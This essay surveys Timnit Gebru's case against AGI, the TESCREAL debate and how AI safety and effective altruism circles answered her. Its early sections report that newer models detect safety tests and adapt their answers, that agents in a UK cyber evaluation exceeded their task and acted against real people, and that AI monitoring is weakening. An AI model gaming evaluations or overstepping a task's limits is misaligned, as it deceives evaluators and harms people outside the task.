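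In practice, testers look for particular dangers, having given up on listing every use. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two years testing leading models in areas such as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month.

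"Cannot be tested" is too strong, because a tester can check whether a model helps people break into computer networks by writing down the conditions and counting the results. But nobody measures the dangers that testers leave off their list, and problems with everyday Twi are unlikely to be on it.

The tests have also become less reliable. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. A capacitor behaves the same way in the manufacturer's oven as in a customer's radio, but a good result from a model that recognises tests may show only how it behaves when it detects one.

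More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to an AI that it is being tested, but realistic tests can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which staff gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work around the start of October. Monitoring is usually done by a second AI, which reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. But according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

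Regulators could approve a general model for one use at a time. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters can try it on thousands of old letters, have doctors mark the errors, and lock the software so that staff can't use it for anything else. The hospital then has a well-scoped product, even though the model inside it is general. Laptops are treated similarly. Nobody tests a laptop for every program it might run, but a company that writes software for an insulin pump has to test the pump. This approach meets much of Gebru's demand without giving up general models. It does little for a public chatbot, where the users choose the tasks. It also isn't enough for agents that act on their own, because the agents in the British cyber test had a defined task and went beyond it.

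### The case against AGI without eugenics

Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's single guiding goal. The group includes Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the model cards paper with Gebru. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they have the same aim because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "general" in the literature, from handling many kinds of task to surprising people, and here they cite Gebru and Torres on testing. They add that "holistic" benchmarks are usually collections of narrow tests, which may not match what users need.

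They recommend pursuing a variety of specific goals and giving affected communities and other disciplines a larger role in choosing them. They also object that a few large companies have the computing power to set the field's direction. These points include all of Gebru's main practical conclusions, none of which depends on her claims about Galton or transhumanism.

They don't say that AGI is inherently unsafe. They consider the reply that researchers only need a better definition, perhaps a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars, and admit that someone might avoid the traps and keep AGI as a goal. They reject this approach mainly because a single goal would crowd out others, and because a careful definition wouldn't stop the hype that "AGI" now attracts. They cite Gebru and Torres among researchers who dispute the motives for building AGI, but don't discuss those motives further.

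## How did people in AI safety and effective altruism respond?

The talk itself got very little response. A member of the EA Forum posted the video with an unrelated lecture by the philosopher Seth Lazar, presenting both as interesting talks from outside the AI safety community. The member linked to a later point in the video and predicted that many readers would agree with Gebru's closing argument about safety. The post has five comments and a score of -7.

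The first commenter thought Lazar's lecture looked interesting and dismissed Gebru's as "bad on purpose to make you click". A second, who had skimmed the talk from minute 37, called this very unfair. The second commenter found nothing groundbreaking in the talk, and thought Gebru gave too much weight to harms to marginalised groups and was a bit naive about extinction risk, but agreed with her that hype about AGI encourages companies to race. Customers can easily switch between language models, so the companies selling them compete much as in any other market. Talk of an arms race makes sense only if people expect some future system to give its owner a decisive advantage, and the commenter thought this expectation came from rather speculative ideas about AGI.

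The commenter also thought Gebru was right to ask whether people in AI safety would serve everyone or only their own priorities. The commenter's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI apparently once planned to build an AGI and use it to stop anyone else from building one. Success would have given its staff extraordinary power, which the commenter doubted they were qualified to hold.

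The same commenter accused Gebru of making one factual error when she claimed that AI safety advocates encourage people to work at AGI companies. Someone who hadn't watched the video replied that advocates "absolutely do", citing the job board of 80,000 Hours, EA's career-advice organisation, which was then encouraging work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The commenter accepted this and explained that the claim had seemed to be about Yudkowsky, whom Gebru had mentioned just before. Gebru was right about the career advice. It is harder to say whether the advice does harm, because a safety researcher at OpenAI might make its models both less dangerous and easier to sell.

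Nobody in the thread mentioned eugenics or discussed whether engineers can test a machine with no defined purpose. Five comments are too few to show what the movement thought.

### Replies from the people she criticised

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom Gebru criticised by name, seem never to have published a reply to the keynote. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, Bostrom's former Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher David Krueger and Goertzel apparently did not either. Some of them may have replied on Twitter, where much of this argument took place, but old exchanges there are hard to find.

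Bostrom had addressed eugenics a month before Gebru spoke, in his apology for the 1996 email. He wrote that he did not support it "as the term is commonly understood", Vice reported, and he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Bostrom (2023) later added to the apology that Oxford University investigators had told him in August 2023 that they did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Their finding is relevant to Gebru's use of the email as evidence of his attitudes, but not to her claim about where AGI came from.

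Krueger (2023) addressed a closely related issue in April 2023, in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* He granted that the risk of extinction is more speculative than bias in existing systems, but thought that the basic solution to both was the same and that a robust public discussion was long overdue.

The most detailed rebuttal of the talk came from outside AI safety, in an April 2023 article by the hostile technology commentator Mike Solana. He mainly objected that Gebru presented men who warn about AGI as obsessed with building it. He quoted Bostrom comparing humanity to "children playing with a bomb" and pointed out that Yudkowsky was the best-known advocate of stopping AI altogether. Solana thought Sam Altman was the only man Gebru named who fitted her description.

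Solana also accused her of contradicting herself, because she treated AGI both as a marketing ploy and as something too dangerous to build. But a product can be both oversold and dangerous, because people who believe a company's exaggerated claims about what a chatbot knows will trust it with questions it gets wrong. Solana granted that it is dangerous to give up critical thinking to a machine that supposedly knows everything. He also agreed with Gebru about deepfake pornography and about the concentration of power that would follow if OpenAI managed to "replace everything".

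He was more puzzled by her reaction to an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru attacked the letter even though she wanted companies to stop building AGI. Solana put this down to envy of the attention it got. Gebru gave a different reason at the Truthdig event that July. She did not trust the people calling for a pause, and thought they were drawing attention away from what the companies were already doing. She and her colleagues had written a one-page response asking people to look instead at synthetic text polluting the information supply, exploited and displaced workers, and the use of AI against refugees at borders.

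### "Two sides of the same coin"

Gebru responds to the objection that her targets oppose AGI by arguing that promising utopia and warning of apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". She said at the Truthdig event that in both cases, a small group believes that AGI will decide humanity's fate and that its own members must be the guardians. According to Torres, "accelerationists" and "doomers" imagine much the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

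Gebru supported this with a history of the companies in which alarm about each one led someone to start the next. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk and others panicked and founded OpenAI, which was supposed to be open. OpenAI then took large sums from Microsoft, and some of its staff, who thought it wasn't committed enough to EA's concerns, left to start Anthropic. Gebru said that most of Anthropic's early money came from Sam Bankman-Fried. Finally, Musk signed the pause letter and, in her telling, announced his own company, xAI, "the next day".

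Her account of the last step is wrong, since Musk announced xAI in July 2023, more than three months after the letter. The general pattern still fits him well. ArcaMax reports that he backed OpenAI with tens of millions of dollars, expecting it to remain a non-profit that built safe AI for the public's benefit, and that he later sued it. Solana defends Musk as someone who merely fears AGI, but leaves out this money. The history doesn't reveal Musk's motive, though, because either fear of AGI or a wish to control it could have led him to found OpenAI.

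Yudkowsky's record is also more complicated than Solana suggested. According to Torres, Yudkowsky became anxious about the singularity only in the early 2000s, and MIRI's reported plan to build an AGI first would have made him both a promoter and an opponent of AGI. He has since argued for stopping. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel wrote a rebuttal. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025) sided with Goertzel and recalled that Clark, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had been on the same mailing list in the late 1990s. The shared mailing list is good evidence for the overlap that Gebru and Torres describe, but Yudkowsky and Goertzel still reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone should build AGI.

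### Safety advocates against the labs

By 2026 many AI safety advocates were attacking the companies that build AGI, which they would have little reason to do if their warnings were only another way of promoting it. An EA Forum author criticised Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and thought that fundraising and competition shaped the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules did. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

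Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, was among those Gebru had blamed for the cycle of panic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he was criticising AI companies for working with the military after many of them had broadly prohibited it. Gebru had made a similar complaint at the Truthdig event, when she said Google pushed out her fellow critic Meredith Whittaker for talking about its military use of AI.

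The sharpest break came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety joined a coalition against Anthropic shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. In 2023, the non-profit had persuaded the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the coalition signed, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its safety reputation to court investors and employees, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also accused Anthropic of trying to consolidate power.

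Much of this is close to Gebru's own view. Four years earlier, her Wired essay had accused effective altruists of creating a race in the name of safety. But the signatories don't all share her reasons, or one another's. Soares and Tegmark signed, and so did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name "Beff Jezos" for wanting AI development to go faster. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Signing therefore shows that someone distrusts Anthropic, but it may not show whether they want anyone to build AGI.

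Gebru said that the people building AI were also warning about it, and this still fits many people inside the companies. By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms had signed a public statement about pacing frontier AI development. Nearly half worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

Soares is a much harder case for Gebru. He shares the belief that AGI would decide humanity's future, so he may well belong with the people she criticizes, but he wants nobody to build it and attacks the companies that try. Gebru could reply that even a sincere warning works as an advertisement, because it makes a chatbot sound like the beginning of something godlike. But that is a claim about how investors and customers react, which the founders' biographies can't establish.

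### The argument over the label

As the acronym spread, Gebru began to apply it to people with no history in transhumanism. In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). At the Truthdig event, she said that Bengio had not belonged to it before and had changed his mind after talking to Tegmark. She attributed Geoffrey Hinton's similar change partly to his former student Ilya Sutskever having co-founded OpenAI. By her account, Hinton had told CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule compared with his. That may be the closest any leading scientist worried about extinction came to answering her directly.

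Personal influence may well explain how the two men came to the subject, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. And if citing Bostrom is enough to put someone in the bundle, anyone persuaded by his arguments about AI belongs to it, whatever they think about posthumans or eugenics.

Brennan made a related complaint in 2024, in the best-known reply from someone sympathetic to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are to blame for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both take voting and equal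 laws for granted, and argues that people outside Silicon Valley need to have such shared assumptions pointed out.

Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat people who share the premises of a debate as believers in a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Most of the essay is directed at Torres, who had said at the Truthdig event that they left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. Torres feared that almost any means might seem justified if the end is paradise. Brennan answers that effective altruists argue about extreme thought experiments but seldom act on them, and that they call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". In practice, Brennan says, they raise money, advise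 governments and talk to journalists, like any other movement.

Some readers on the EA Forum thought this let the movement off too lightly. One commenter on Brennan's essay argued that Bankman-Fried would probably not have committed one of the largest frauds in history if EA had not existed. Others replied that he behaved like an ordinary fraudster, and that his long-term investments near the end made no sense even for someone coldly trying to maximise donations. These replies give good reason to doubt that he was carrying out a philosophical plan, but they don't remove the first commenter's worry that a few people with flawed values could do far more damage if they controlled a very powerful AI.

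Brennan's essay does not discuss eugenics, because the passage on it interrupted the flow. Brennan posted that passage on a blog instead. One commenter tried to reconstruct the charge without referring to Galton. In this version, longtermists sometimes move money from the global poor to "capacity building" for people who work on longtermist causes. Those people are mostly white and the people who lose out mostly aren't, so the result could favour some genetic groups over others without anyone intending it. Supporting this argument would require evidence about budgets, which would be easier to get than evidence about motives. But the argument describes an unequal effect of charity, which most people would not call eugenics.

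### Two attempts to understand the critics

Other responses focused more on how to deal with Gebru than on whether she was right. After seeing angry tweets about TESCREAL, a LessWrong member wrote a post proposing "understanding and kindness". The member emailed Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, one of her co-authors on the language-model paper, to praise their work and express regret for the harsh treatment they had received, and invited others to do the same. The member believed that the two camps wanted nearly the same things and disagreed mainly about how likely the singularity was.

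Several commenters thought the effort pointless because they had never seen Gebru argue charitably with an opponent. One called her group a tiny corner of the internet that wasn't worth engaging with, which another commenter later called obviously wrong in hindsight. A commenter with more practical advice warned that the friendly email might sound condescending, and that suggesting people join groups working on bias might look like a plan to infiltrate them. The commenter recommended doing useful work on surveillance, predictive policing and misinformation instead. This advice takes Gebru's concerns more seriously than the email did. Her disagreement with AI safety is also about who gets money and power, so agreeing on how likely a singularity is would not resolve it.

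The EA Forum essay took the opposite approach and traced the critics' own intellectual roots. Its author invented a deliberately clumsy rival label, "R9PRESENTATIONALism", for a set of beliefs that supposedly descends from early modern polemics against Calvinism and now underlies most left-wing opposition to EA and AI safety. One reader asked whether it was satire. Another was fascinated but asked how to check any of it, and the author admitted leaving out the sources. A third objected that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress as such, but criticise a particular group's use of vague promises about it. The essay is hardly usable as history, but it shows how easily someone can trace almost any set of opinions to sinister origins.

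### Gebru's position in 2026

Gebru has not softened her view. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She considered claims of existential risk overblown and said the companies were really engaged in "regulatory capture", shaping the rules meant to restrain them. A month later she discussed the same theme on a podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), in which Duran asks whether the story of a machine that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

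Soares and Tegmark put their names to the complaint about self-serving lobbying that autumn. They would not accept the rest, because they think the danger is real and that the companies are understating it.

Simon & Schuster will publish Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, in the United States on 16 February 2027. The British edition follows on 2 March, according to the bookseller Rarewaves' *Deep Unlearning* listing. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists the book under an earlier title, *The View from Somewhere*. The publisher describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, and "as much about ideology as it is about technology". Brittle Paper (2026) reported that Gebru said her editors had cut 50,000 words.
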